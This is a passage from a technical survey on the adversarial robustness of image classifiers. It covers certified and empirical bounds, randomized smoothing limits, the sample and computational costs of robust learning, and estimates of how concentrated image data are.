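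Finding collisions behind several ReLU layers is a hard optimization problem. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, so Bhagoji and colleagues start from the midpoint of the two inputs, find the collision that needs the smallest perturbation within the current region, and move to a neighbouring region when that could reduce the perturbation further. The search may miss the smallest perturbation overall, but every collision it finds is real, so the lower bound is valid even if it is weak.

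The method was applied to two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion MNIST. In small fully connected networks, the first linear layer raised the lowest attainable loss above that for the raw images, and the first set of ReLUs raised it further. Narrower layers raised it more. A linear convolutional layer, which produces more numbers than it receives, did not measurably raise it. Adversarial training gave more robust features than ordinary training, though a larger training budget did not always help.

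The bound accounts only for exact collisions, where different inputs produce identical features. Leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of each negative number, create no collisions. If they replaced the ReLUs, features that were once identical might differ by a thousandth, and only an extremely sensitive later layer could separate them. The bound would then show no loss, although training might never find a robust classifier.

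A guarantee in the opposite direction has to limit how far features can move. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) proves that if a feature extractor stretches distances near an input by at most a factor $L$, and the classifier behind it withstands feature changes up to $\varepsilon$, the whole system withstands input changes up to $\varepsilon/L$. The paper's training method encourages a small $L$ by penalizing large feature changes under random noise. The best MNIST model kept 52.9 percent accuracy under an attack with a budget of 0.20 that defeated the unconstrained models. Random noise can miss the worst direction, so this accuracy is an empirical result without a guarantee.

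### The embedding limit on randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes any classifier more stable by classifying many randomly perturbed copies of the input and returning the most frequent answer. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the original classifier gives the winning label with probability $\rho>\tfrac12$, no L2 perturbation shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\rho)$ changes the answer. The guarantee depends on the network only through ρ, so it applies to networks of any size.

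It is much weaker against L-infinity attacks, and Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, show that a better choice of noise cannot repair this. They treat smoothing as a map that sends each input $x$ to a distribution $q_x$ of noisy inputs, and they allow the noise to vary with $x$ in any way. A useful scheme has to meet two conditions:

- Robustness: if a classifier gives a label with probability at least $\tfrac12+s$ under $q_x$, it gives that label with probability at least $\tfrac12$ under $q_y$ for every $y$ within ε of $x$.
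- Accuracy: if $x$ and $y$ are at least 1 apart, some classifier's probability of giving a label differs by at least ℓ between $q_x$ and $q_y$.

Together these conditions require nearby inputs to have similar distributions and distant inputs to have distinguishable ones, as measured by total variation distance. The map then roughly preserves distances, which makes it a low-distortion embedding of the input space into the space of distributions. Mathematicians already knew which norms allow such an embedding.

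The obstacle is a number called the cotype-2 constant, $C_2$. Take vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$, give each a random sign and add them up. The constant is the smallest $C$ for which the average length of the sum is always at least

$$\frac1C\Big(\sum_j\|x_j\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

In the L-infinity norm, let the vectors be the $d$ coordinate directions. Every signed sum has entries of 1 and −1, so its length is 1, while the square root is $\sqrt d$. Hence $C_2$ is at least $\sqrt d$. For total variation distance the corresponding constant does not grow with dimension, and an embedding can't remove the mismatch. The theorem of Yang and colleagues states that, when $s/\ell$ is small enough,

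$$\varepsilon\le K\,\frac{(s/\ell)^{1/4}}{C_2}$$

for a universal constant $K$. The certifiable L-infinity radius therefore shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$. For L1 and L2 it need not shrink, but it can't grow with the dimension either.

Gaussian noise already attains this rate. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.99, the L2 radius is 2.33. A perturbation's L2 norm can be $\sqrt d$ times its L-infinity norm, so the certified L-infinity radius is 0.042 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 0.006 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 coordinates.

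The accuracy condition that Yang and colleagues call very mild is demanding in that it requires the scheme to distinguish every pair of inputs at L-infinity distance 1, including two pictures that differ in a single pixel. A particular task may never need this. Suppose one class consists of an all-black 32-by-32 picture and the other of an all-white one. Their L2 distance is 55, so they remain easy to tell apart under noise with σ = 10. If the original classifier checks whether the average pixel value exceeds one half, smoothing certifies every L-infinity budget below 0.5, which is the most any classifier could withstand.

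The theorem also covers only certificates computed from ρ. Yang and colleagues point out that one can collect more information about the original classifier, as an earlier algorithm did using about 100 times as much computation. They prove the limit for two classes, and it might not apply to a certificate that used more than two classes at once. It does apply to current certificates, because they compare only the two most likely labels.

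## The case that robust and accurate classifiers exist but are hard to learn

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody had found the right algorithm yet.

Supporters of the learning-failure view reject the first reason, at least for photographs, but disagree about which of the others is to blame. They often argue that a robust classifier must exist because people classify images robustly. This is weak evidence because people also supply the labels, so a change too small for them to see could hardly make them wrong. Measurements of the data are better evidence that a robust classifier exists.

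### How far apart image classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured class separation in four image datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes). For each training and test image, they found the L-infinity distance to the nearest training image with a different label.

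| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training | First distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

Zero robust error is possible when the distance between classes exceeds 2ε. All four datasets meet this condition, although SVHN does so only after three of its 73,257 training examples are removed, including a duplicated image with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and noisy images.

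Large L-infinity distances are expected, because two pictures that differ by 0.2 in a single pixel value are at least 0.2 apart. L-infinity is still the right distance for an L-infinity adversary. However, the underlying classes could be closer together than these samples are.

If different classes are at least $2r$ apart, assigning each input to the nearest class is accurate and withstands every attack with budget $\varepsilon<r$, as in the model of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell. Yang and colleagues add that a classifier can do this with scores that vary smoothly. They give class $i$ the score $\mathrm{dist}_i(x)/r$, where $\mathrm{dist}_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible member of class $i$, and choose the class with the lowest score. An input of class $y$ scores 0 for $y$ and at least 2 for every other class. An attack with $\varepsilon<r$ changes each score by less than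 1, so $y$ keeps the lowest score.

A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output changes by at most $L$ times the distance its input moves. These scores are $1/r$-Lipschitz, so a robust classifier doesn't need to change its scores abruptly. This classifier has zero clean error and zero robust error at budgets below $r$, so at those budgets there is no positive lower bound on robust error and no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. This conclusion doesn't apply to the Gaussian trade-off examples because Gaussian classes overlap everywhere.

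However, the scores use the distance to every possible member of a class. Someone with only a training set would have to use the training examples instead, which gives the nearest-neighbour classifier. That classifier needs a dense training set.

### What localization has to do with it

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer is localization, which they call concentration. They place the inputs in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions and assume that no L2 attack of size ε leaves the ball. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ, then for at least one class there is a set $S$ that holds at least $1-\delta$ of the class's probability and satisfies

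$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le e^{-n\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A),$$

where $A$ is the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

To prove it, take a class on which the classifier's robust error is at most δ, and let $S$ contain the points whose whole ε-neighbourhood lies in $A$. Expanding $S$ by ε stays inside $A$. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality says that the $n$-th root of volume grows at least additively when one set expands by another, so

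$$\mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/n}\ge \mathrm{Vol}(S)^{1/n}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Vol}(B)^{1/n},$$

with $B$ the unit ball. Since $A$ fits inside $B$, this gives $\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)$, and $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is at most $e^{-n\varepsilon}$.

The condition is weaker than it sounds. Shrinking 32-by-32 colour pictures to fit the unit ball reduces an L2 budget of 0.5 to about 0.018, so $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ is about $10^{-24}$. In 3,072 dimensions, reducing the ball's radius by just 1.8 percent also leaves about that fraction of its volume. The theorem assumes that attacks never leave the ball, which already confines every class to such a smaller ball, whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem's contribution is to replace the volume of the whole ball with the volume of $A$.

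Localization isn't sufficient either, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require each class $k$ to have a set $S_k$ that holds at least $1-\delta$ of its probability, with at most a share $\gamma$ of class $k$ lying within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most $\delta+\gamma$. If we delete from each $S_k$ everything within $2\varepsilon$ of the other sets, what remains of any two sets is more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the classifier can output $k$ everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of what remains of $S_k$. This argument requires the classes to be separated, with a few exceptions, and doesn't depend on the volume of the sets.

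Their example on a sphere shows how such data fall outside the concentration theorems. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a pole, measured along the surface, and its distance from the pole is uniformly distributed. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply to class 1 because its density is unbounded near the pole. In 500 dimensions, almost all of class 2 lies near the equator, so a cut about halfway between the pole and the equator makes almost no errors against an adversary with a budget of 0.6.

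### Is the trade-off a fault of simple classifiers?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, accepted that accuracy and robustness conflict in practice but suggested that the conflict comes from the classifiers people use. In his first example, every input has $n$ coordinates. Each coordinate independently equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The adversary has an L-infinity budget of 0.5.

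With $n=10{,}000$, adding up the coordinates and taking the sign gives a clean error of 2.3 percent. The sum is typically about 200 in the right direction, but the adversary can shift it by 5,000, so the robust error is practically 100 percent. A classifier that uses a single coordinate withstands the attack and is right 51 percent of the time. Nakkiran proves that for classifiers that add up some subset of the coordinates,

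$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

for a constant $\gamma>0$ that does not depend on $n$. Yet rounding every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding undoes the attack completely, and both errors are then 2.3 percent.

Like the example of Tsipras and colleagues, this one has many weak coordinates that are useful only together. But any two distinct inputs here are 2 apart in L-infinity distance, so the adversary can never make them coincide. In the Gaussian example the adversary can make inputs coincide, and using a more complex classifier doesn't help.

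Rounding is a small addition to a linear classifier, so Nakkiran gives a second example in which a robust classifier must be far more complex. Let $z$ be a random string of $n$ bits and let $g$ be a yes-or-no function of $z$ that no algorithm can predict noticeably better than chance without exponential running time. The input consists of $z$ and one extra coordinate equal to $\varepsilon g(z)$, and the label is $g(z)$. Without an adversary, a classifier can read the label off the extra coordinate. An adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to compute $g$ from $z$. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but for the argument to apply in practice, $g$ only has to be too hard for networks of the size in use.

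### How far the best boundary moves

Even when the data make robustness and accuracy conflict, the optimal robust classifier can be close to the most accurate one for small ε. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the boundary of an optimal robust classifier with the Bayes boundary, where the two classes are equally likely. Within any bounded region, the distance between them is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and a constant times $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if it has corners. An earlier result by two of them gave only a bound of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions, which shrinks very slowly with ε when $d$ is large.

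The smooth case has a short heuristic proof. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ be the densities of the two classes, each weighted by how common it is. Consider a point $x$ on the robust boundary, and let ν be the direction pointing out of the region labelled 1. Pushing the boundary outward slightly saves the class 1 inputs near $x-\varepsilon\nu$ and exposes the class 0 inputs near $x+\varepsilon\nu$. At the optimum these effects balance, so

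$$\rho_1(x-\varepsilon\nu)\approx\rho_0(x+\varepsilon\nu).$$

The curvature of the boundary also adds a correction, which is of order ε at the point farthest from the Bayes boundary, the only point the argument needs. The densities change little over a distance of ε, so $\rho_1(x)/\rho_0(x)$ is within order ε of 1. Morris and colleagues assume that $\rho_1-\rho_0$ grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary, so that distance must also be of order ε.

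The optimal robust classifier rounds off the tip of a corner. Cutting off a piece of size $r$ shortens the boundary, which lowers the robust error by order $\varepsilon r$. It also mislabels an area of order $r^2$ in which the densities differ by order $r$, which raises the error by order $r^3$. These two effects balance when $r$ is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

This seems to conflict with the Gaussian example of one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones, where an L-infinity budget of 0.1 raised the best classifier's clean error from 7.9 to 15.9 percent. Both the Gaussian calculation and the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues cover all classifiers, so describing the theorem as a result about linear classifiers, as Morris and colleagues do, does not remove the apparent conflict.

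The explanation is that the new theorem measures the distance between boundaries, not clean error. In the Gaussian example, a typical input on the robust boundary is about 0.11 from the clean-optimal boundary in L-infinity distance, roughly the adversary's budget. The typical distance from an input on the clean-optimal boundary to the robust boundary is 0.56. These distances are short, but every coordinate can change by that much at once, and many inputs lie between the two boundaries.

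The result is also local. Both boundaries in this example are flat and pass through the origin at an angle of 45 degrees, so the distance between them grows without limit farther out. The constants can grow with dimension, in proportion to $d$ in the smooth case if the other properties of the densities stay fixed. For 3,072 coordinates and a budget of 0.031, $d\varepsilon$ is 95, but no two pictures are more than 1 apart, so the bound is informative only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

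For small budgets, though, the theorem suggests that robustness reduces clean accuracy only slightly. Near the Bayes boundary the classes are almost equally likely, so moving the boundary by a distance $t$ adds clean error of only order $t^2$. In the Gaussian example, the optimal robust classifier loses 0.02 percentage points of clean accuracy at a budget of 0.01, 0.11 points at 0.02 and 8 points at 0.1.

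All this applies to a classifier that minimizes robust error on the true distribution. Morris and colleagues prove similar bounds for a classifier that minimizes this error on a sample, but for smooth boundaries the bounds require roughly $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ examples. For a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in ten dimensions, that is about $10^{20}$.

### Robust on the training set only

Networks can learn to classify their training images robustly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yang and colleagues, adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 93.5 percent on training images but 43.5 percent on test images. On clean images, training and test accuracy differed by only 16 points. Salvatore and colleagues have since measured robust test accuracies above 70 percent, so the data did not limit robust accuracy to 43.5 percent.

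Yang and colleagues tried to close the gap with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. With TRADES at its strongest setting, dropout narrowed the robust gap from 43 to 26 points. But robust test accuracy rose only from 48.6 to 52.3 percent, and the rest of the narrowing came from a worse fit to the training set. With standard adversarial training, dropout did not improve robust test accuracy.

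### Why robustness can take more examples

A gap between training and test performance usually shrinks with more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Their proof uses two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, with means θ and −θ whose entries have a typical size of 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ of order $d^{1/4}$.

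A single training example, multiplied by its label, can serve as the weights of a linear classifier with a clean error of 1 percent. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels when the classifier sums over thousands of coordinates. An L-infinity adversary can shift the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, and in this sum the noise accumulates instead of cancelling because it makes the $|w_i|$ larger. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The classifier becomes robust once $\varepsilon\sigma/\sqrt n$ falls below about 1, which takes on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples.

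No other learning method does much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that with fewer than order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, the average robust error of any method is close to one half.

Bhagoji and colleagues found the exact minimum. They rescale the problem so that the noise has variance 1 and each entry of the unknown mean is drawn from a normal distribution with variance $1/m$. After $n$ examples, the learner has a best estimate $\hat\mu$ of the mean, and the lowest average robust error of any learning method is

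$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q\!\left(\frac{\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\|\hat\mu-z\|_2}{\sqrt{1+1/(m+n)}}\right)\right],\qquad \hat\mu_i\sim N\!\left(0,\frac{n}{m(m+n)}\right).$$

This is the earlier formula for two known Gaussians, with the estimate in place of the true mean. The published version leaves out the term $1/(m+n)$, which accounts for the learner's remaining uncertainty about the mean and is small in the cases of interest. As with known means, the best classifier against an L-infinity adversary ignores every entry of $\hat\mu$ smaller than ε.

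The table works this out for $d=3{,}072$, σ = 4.8 and a budget of 0.5 in the original units.

| Training examples | Clean error, plain average | Robust error, plain average | Robust error, best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 45% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 40% | 7% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.003% |

Schmidt and colleagues' argument counts only cases in which the adversary can erase the entire estimate. With one example, about 44 of the 3,072 entries are too large to erase, so their bound is nearly zero, although the true minimum is 45 percent.

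The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, much like Nakkiran's. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but one example is enough if the classifier first rounds the coordinates. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a rounding step to an ordinary network gave almost the best robustness then known on MNIST at a budget of 0.1.

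### When the need for data is exponential

A factor of $\sqrt d$ is manageable, but *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) describes data for which the number of examples must grow exponentially with dimension. The first $d-1$ coordinates are random signs, and an unknown function φ of those signs determines the label. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

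A classifier that reads the last coordinate has zero clean error. A classifier built using φ has zero robust error, since it can round the other coordinates, apply φ to them and ignore the last. But an adversary with a budget of δ can erase the last coordinate, and examples of φ at some combinations of signs give no information about its value at other combinations. With 50,000 training examples, 23 dimensions are enough to keep the average robust accuracy of every learning method below 51 percent.

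The construction resembles Nakkiran's second example, but here the learner lacks information rather than computing time. The number of examples it requires is also about the worst possible, because if some classifier withstands an L-infinity budget of δ on data in the unit cube, a nearest-neighbour classifier reaches 99 percent robust accuracy at a budget of $\delta/2$ with $37\lceil1/\delta\rceil^d$ examples.

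Prach and Lampert then looked for the same pattern in photographs, using networks whose scores can't change by more than the input does, which makes robustness easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 0.14, each doubling of the training set raised certified robust accuracy by about 5 percentage points when total computation was held constant. More computation on the same data helped much less. The networks could also fit the training set almost perfectly under attack, so limited capacity didn't hold them back at this dataset size.

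They also found directions that are informative but fragile. The last 1,024 of the 3,072 principal components of CIFAR-10 contain 0.02 percent of the variance, but a standard network trained on them alone reached 39 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the component of an image along these directions typically has a length of about 0.2, and the adversary can remove most of it. The components after the first 512 contain 2 percent of the variance, and a network trained on them reached 85 percent accuracy. The typical length there is about 2, so low variance alone doesn't prevent a robust classifier from using that signal.

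### No extra cost in the worst case

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict these results. They measure the difficulty of a class of rules by its VC dimension $v$, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to $v$. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that if some rule in the class has no robust error, robust learning also needs a number at most proportional to $v$, whatever neighbourhoods the adversary has. Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the ordinary rate when no rule is perfect. The previous upper bound on the number of examples could be exponential in $v$.

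The obvious method, which adversarial training approximates, is to pick the rule with the lowest robust error on the training set. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that this method, like any other that outputs a single rule from the class, can fail even when $v=1$. Each rule may fail somewhere in almost every new neighbourhood. But if different rules fail at different points, most of them are right at any given point, so a majority vote is robust.

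Hanneke and Shaeiri train a rule on each subset of the $n$ examples and combine the rules by vote. Suppose that some rule in the class is perfectly robust on the sample, and that an adversary can fool the vote on $q$ of the examples when each is left out in turn.

1. For each fooled example there is an altered input that at least half of the rules trained without that example get wrong. Those rules make up at least a quarter of all the rules.
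2. It follows by averaging that at least one sixteenth of all subsets produce a rule that is wrong on at least $q/5$ of these altered inputs.
3. A rule trained with an example is right on its whole neighbourhood, so a rule's errors reveal examples that its subset left out. Only a share $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets leave out any particular $q/5$ examples.
4. A class with VC dimension $v$ can produce at most about $(eq/v)^v$ patterns of errors on $q$ inputs. That is too few to account for so many subsets unless $q\le 60v$.

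The share of fooled examples is therefore at most $60v/n$, which bounds the expected robust error on a new input.

This is consistent with the earlier results. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of about $d$, so order $d$ examples suffice for the Gaussian data of Schmidt and colleagues. Ordinary learning on those data is much easier than in the worst case, while robust learning is easier by a smaller margin. In the construction of Prach and Lampert, the robust classifiers can label $2^{d-1}$ sign patterns in every possible way, so a number of examples proportional to $v$ is still exponential in $d$.

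Slightly relaxing the robustness requirement can also remove the need for extra training examples. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes classes of classifiers for which learning to be correct on nearly all of the neighbourhood around each input takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while learning to be correct on all of it takes many more.

### Computational hardness

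Bubeck and colleagues argue that computation is a more likely obstacle than data. If one of $N$ candidate classifiers is robust, testing every candidate on a number of examples proportional to $\log N$ is enough to find a nearly robust one. With $2^d$ candidates, this requires only on the order of $d$ examples, but testing every candidate takes time exponential in $d$.

They construct a task for which no efficient method of a broad type can learn a robust classifier. The data look like an ordinary Gaussian in almost every direction. In a hidden subspace of a few dimensions, the two classes are far apart, but each has nearly the same averages, variances and higher moments as the Gaussian. A learner that found the subspace could withstand large perturbations, and the number of examples needed to identify it grows only polynomially with $d$. A simple linear rule also separates the classes on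 clean data, though not robustly.

The hardness proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which query the average of a function over the distribution, up to a small error, rather than using individual examples. Gradient descent and logistic regression are examples. Even with exponentially accurate answers, such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to become robust to small perturbations. The proof does not cover nearest neighbours, although Bubeck and colleagues expect them to need exponentially many examples. A follow-up that Nakkiran cites derives hardness for every polynomial-time algorithm from standard cryptographic assumptions.

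Montasser proves a different limit, on how many times a learner must call a subroutine that finds the rule with the lowest robust error on any sample it is given. For some classes of rules, the learner needs at least $2^{v+1}-1$ calls, no matter how many examples it has. With fewer calls, there are data on which its robust error exceeds 20 percent at least a third of the time. Ordinary learning needs only three calls to the corresponding subroutine. Many natural classes need far fewer calls than the worst case, about $v$ for linear classifiers, and the calls can run in parallel. For deep networks, however, adversarial training only approximates the subroutine, so the guarantee doesn't carry over.

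## Are natural images concentrated enough for the inevitability theorems?

For a sphere or a Gaussian, mathematicians know which sets expand least. For photographs nobody does, so researchers have to search for such sets in samples. The quantity they want is

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon):\mu(E)\ge\alpha\},$$

the smallest probability a set can have after expanding by ε if it starts with at least α. Under the error-region definition, every classifier with a clean error of at least α has a robust error of at least $h(\alpha,\varepsilon)$. This is a conditional bound. If $h$ is close to 1 for images, even a few mistakes make a classifier vulnerable almost everywhere. If $h$ is close to α, concentration forces almost no vulnerability.

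### Searching without overfitting

Concentration can be estimated by replacing probabilities with shares of a sample and looking for the set whose share grows least when expanded by ε, but only if the choice of sets is restricted. Images in a sample are usually much farther apart than ε, so without a restriction, any 5 percent of them can be chosen as the set, and expanding it adds no other sampled images. The set then appears not to have grown at all.

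In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore search only a simple family of sets. If the share of samples in each set is within δ of its true probability, for every set in the family and every expanded set, then the estimate lies between $h(\alpha-\delta,\varepsilon)-\delta$ and $h(\alpha+\delta,\varepsilon)+\delta$, with $h$ restricted to that family. The expanded sets must also be simple, which rules out some natural choices. When they tried sets defined by neural networks, the results on training and test images differed widely.

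For L-infinity attacks they cover the dense parts of the data with boxes and treat everything well outside the boxes as the error set:

1. Rank the training images by their distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the densest share $q$.
2. Group these images into $T$ clusters and put the smallest possible box around each, centred on the cluster's mean.
3. Let the error set be everything more than ε outside all the boxes. An image inside a box is then safe from attack.
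4. Adjust $q$ until the error set holds just over a share α of the images.

For L2 attacks, they build the error set from balls centred on training images, adding one ball at a time. In both cases, the estimate converges to the true $h$ as the number of boxes or balls, $T$, grows, if the sample size grows as $T^4$. For the 40 boxes they used on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, that would be about 2.6 million images, but CIFAR-10 has 60,000. Overfitting did occur at a budget of 16/255, where their best error set expanded to 19.8 percent of the training images but 28.8 percent of the test images.

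They compared these sets with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Madry and colleagues. The network's clean error was 12.7 percent, and its robust error at 8/255 was 53.0 percent. An error set of similar size expanded to only 29.2 percent, so concentration could not account for the rest of the network's robust error. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the network's robust error was 10.7 percent and the error set expanded to 8.3 percent, which suggested that the network was nearly as robust as concentration allowed.

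### Half-spaces

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) overturned that last conclusion with a better search, which looked only at half-spaces. The distance from a point $x$ to the half-space $w\cdot x+b\le0$ has a simple formula, which for L-infinity is $(w\cdot x+b)/\sum_i|w_i|$. Expanding a half-space gives another half-space, so the expanded family is as simple as the original.

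A good half-space needs a direction $w$ in which the data vary widely but whose weights have a small total size $\sum_i|w_i|$. These aims conflict because the direction of greatest variance usually involves many pixels, while a direction along a single pixel has the smallest total weight. The algorithm computes the principal components of the data and raises the entries of each to increasing powers, which gradually turns it towards a single pixel. It keeps the best direction it finds.

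Prescott and colleagues first tested both methods on 784-dimensional Gaussian data, where the true value of $h$ is known. For a set holding 5 percent of the probability and an L-infinity budget of 1, that value is 25.95 percent. The half-space search gave 26.4 percent and the box method 89.8 percent. The table shows the test results on images.

| Dataset | Minimum clean error | L-infinity budget | Robust error, boxes | Robust error, half-spaces |
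|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 18.9% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

The half-space figures are barely above the minimum clean error, and a rough calculation with one pixel shows why. A CIFAR-10 pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a budget of 8/255 can move it by about an eighth of a standard deviation. If pixel values were Gaussian, the 5 percent of images with the highest values at a given pixel would expand to 6.4 percent.

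Half-spaces do not always expand the least. On MNIST with an L2 budget of 4.74, a union of balls expanded from 1.1 to 10.1 percent, while a half-space found by Gilmer and colleagues' earlier method expanded from 1.2 to 23.4 percent.

### Why the evidence runs in one direction

Each of these searches finds a particular set, so it can only give an upper bound on $h$. An upper bound can refute the claim that images are too concentrated for robust classification, but can't establish it.

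The general sampling theorem is little help for the refutation. With the constants in the proof of Prescott and colleagues, estimating $h$ for half-spaces to within one percentage point in 3,072 dimensions would take over 20 billion images. The refutation doesn't need the theorem, because once the search has fixed a half-space, one can count how many held-out images its expansion contains. With 30,000 test images, the standard error of the 6.3 percent figure is about 0.14 percentage points.

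No similar count can prove that data *are* concentrated. Suppose we draw a trillion points from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and define a distribution that picks one of them at random. The points are all more than 60 apart, so at a budget of 3 this distribution isn't concentrated at all. Yet 60,000 draws from it would almost certainly contain no repeats and would look exactly like draws from the Gaussian. A lower limit on $h$ therefore needs an assumption about the data as well as a sample.

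Analyses usually assume that a generator produced the images. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) extends the approach of Fawzi and colleagues to a separate generator for each class. It gives a lower bound on robust error that depends mainly on the perturbation budget divided by the largest factor by which a generator locally stretches distances.

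However, concentration measured on images from such generators may reflect how the generators are built more than how real photographs are distributed. *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025) shows that a standard generator with Gaussian inputs can produce only light-tailed data, regardless of the tails of the real data. *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) proves an approximate concentration property for images from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

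### Adding the labels

It would be odd for a classifier to misclassify only the images with one very bright pixel. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that the estimates are so low because $h$ ignores labels. Shuffling the labels of all the images in CIFAR-10 would leave $h$ unchanged.

Their example has two round Gaussian clusters, with the class boundary halfway between them. The error set that expands least is a half-space on the far side of one cluster. Every point there lies far from the boundary and has neighbours of the same class, so any sensible method would classify it correctly. Real mistakes are more likely near the boundary, where an error set quickly takes in more of the data as it expands.

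To exclude such artificial error sets, they require the set to contain ambiguous images. Let $\eta_y$ be the share of people who give an image the label $y$, and let $c$ be its official label. The image's label uncertainty is

$$1-\eta_c+\max_{y\ne c}\eta_y.$$

An image's label uncertainty is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. For example, an image officially labelled "cat" that 70 percent of people call a cat and 20 percent call a dog scores 0.5. The labels come from CIFAR-10H, which records many people's judgments of each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average uncertainty is below 0.1 across all the images, but was between 0.17 and 0.23 across those that leading robust networks misclassified. Zhang and Evans therefore considered only sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17,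 and searched for the one that expands least.

This lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90 to 82 percent for classifiers with a clean error of at least 8 percent, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The best trained network at the time reached 66 percent. At a clean error of 5 percent, the limit fell only from 92.4 to 91.0 percent, not much more than the variation between runs. For L2 attacks with a budget of 1.5, the limit fell from 91.8 to 82.9 percent.

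Zhang and Evans's search found one set with a small expansion, so apart from sampling error, the true robustness limit for such classifiers is at least 82 percent. This doesn't establish that 82 percent is the most robustness one can hope for, as they describe it. A better search might raise this estimate, just as using half-spaces raised the earlier one from 82 to 94 percent. Their condition is also easy to satisfy because it applies to the set's average uncertainty. About 2 percent of test images have an uncertainty above 0.7, so an error set made of those images and another 6 percent with no ambiguity would average at least 0.175.

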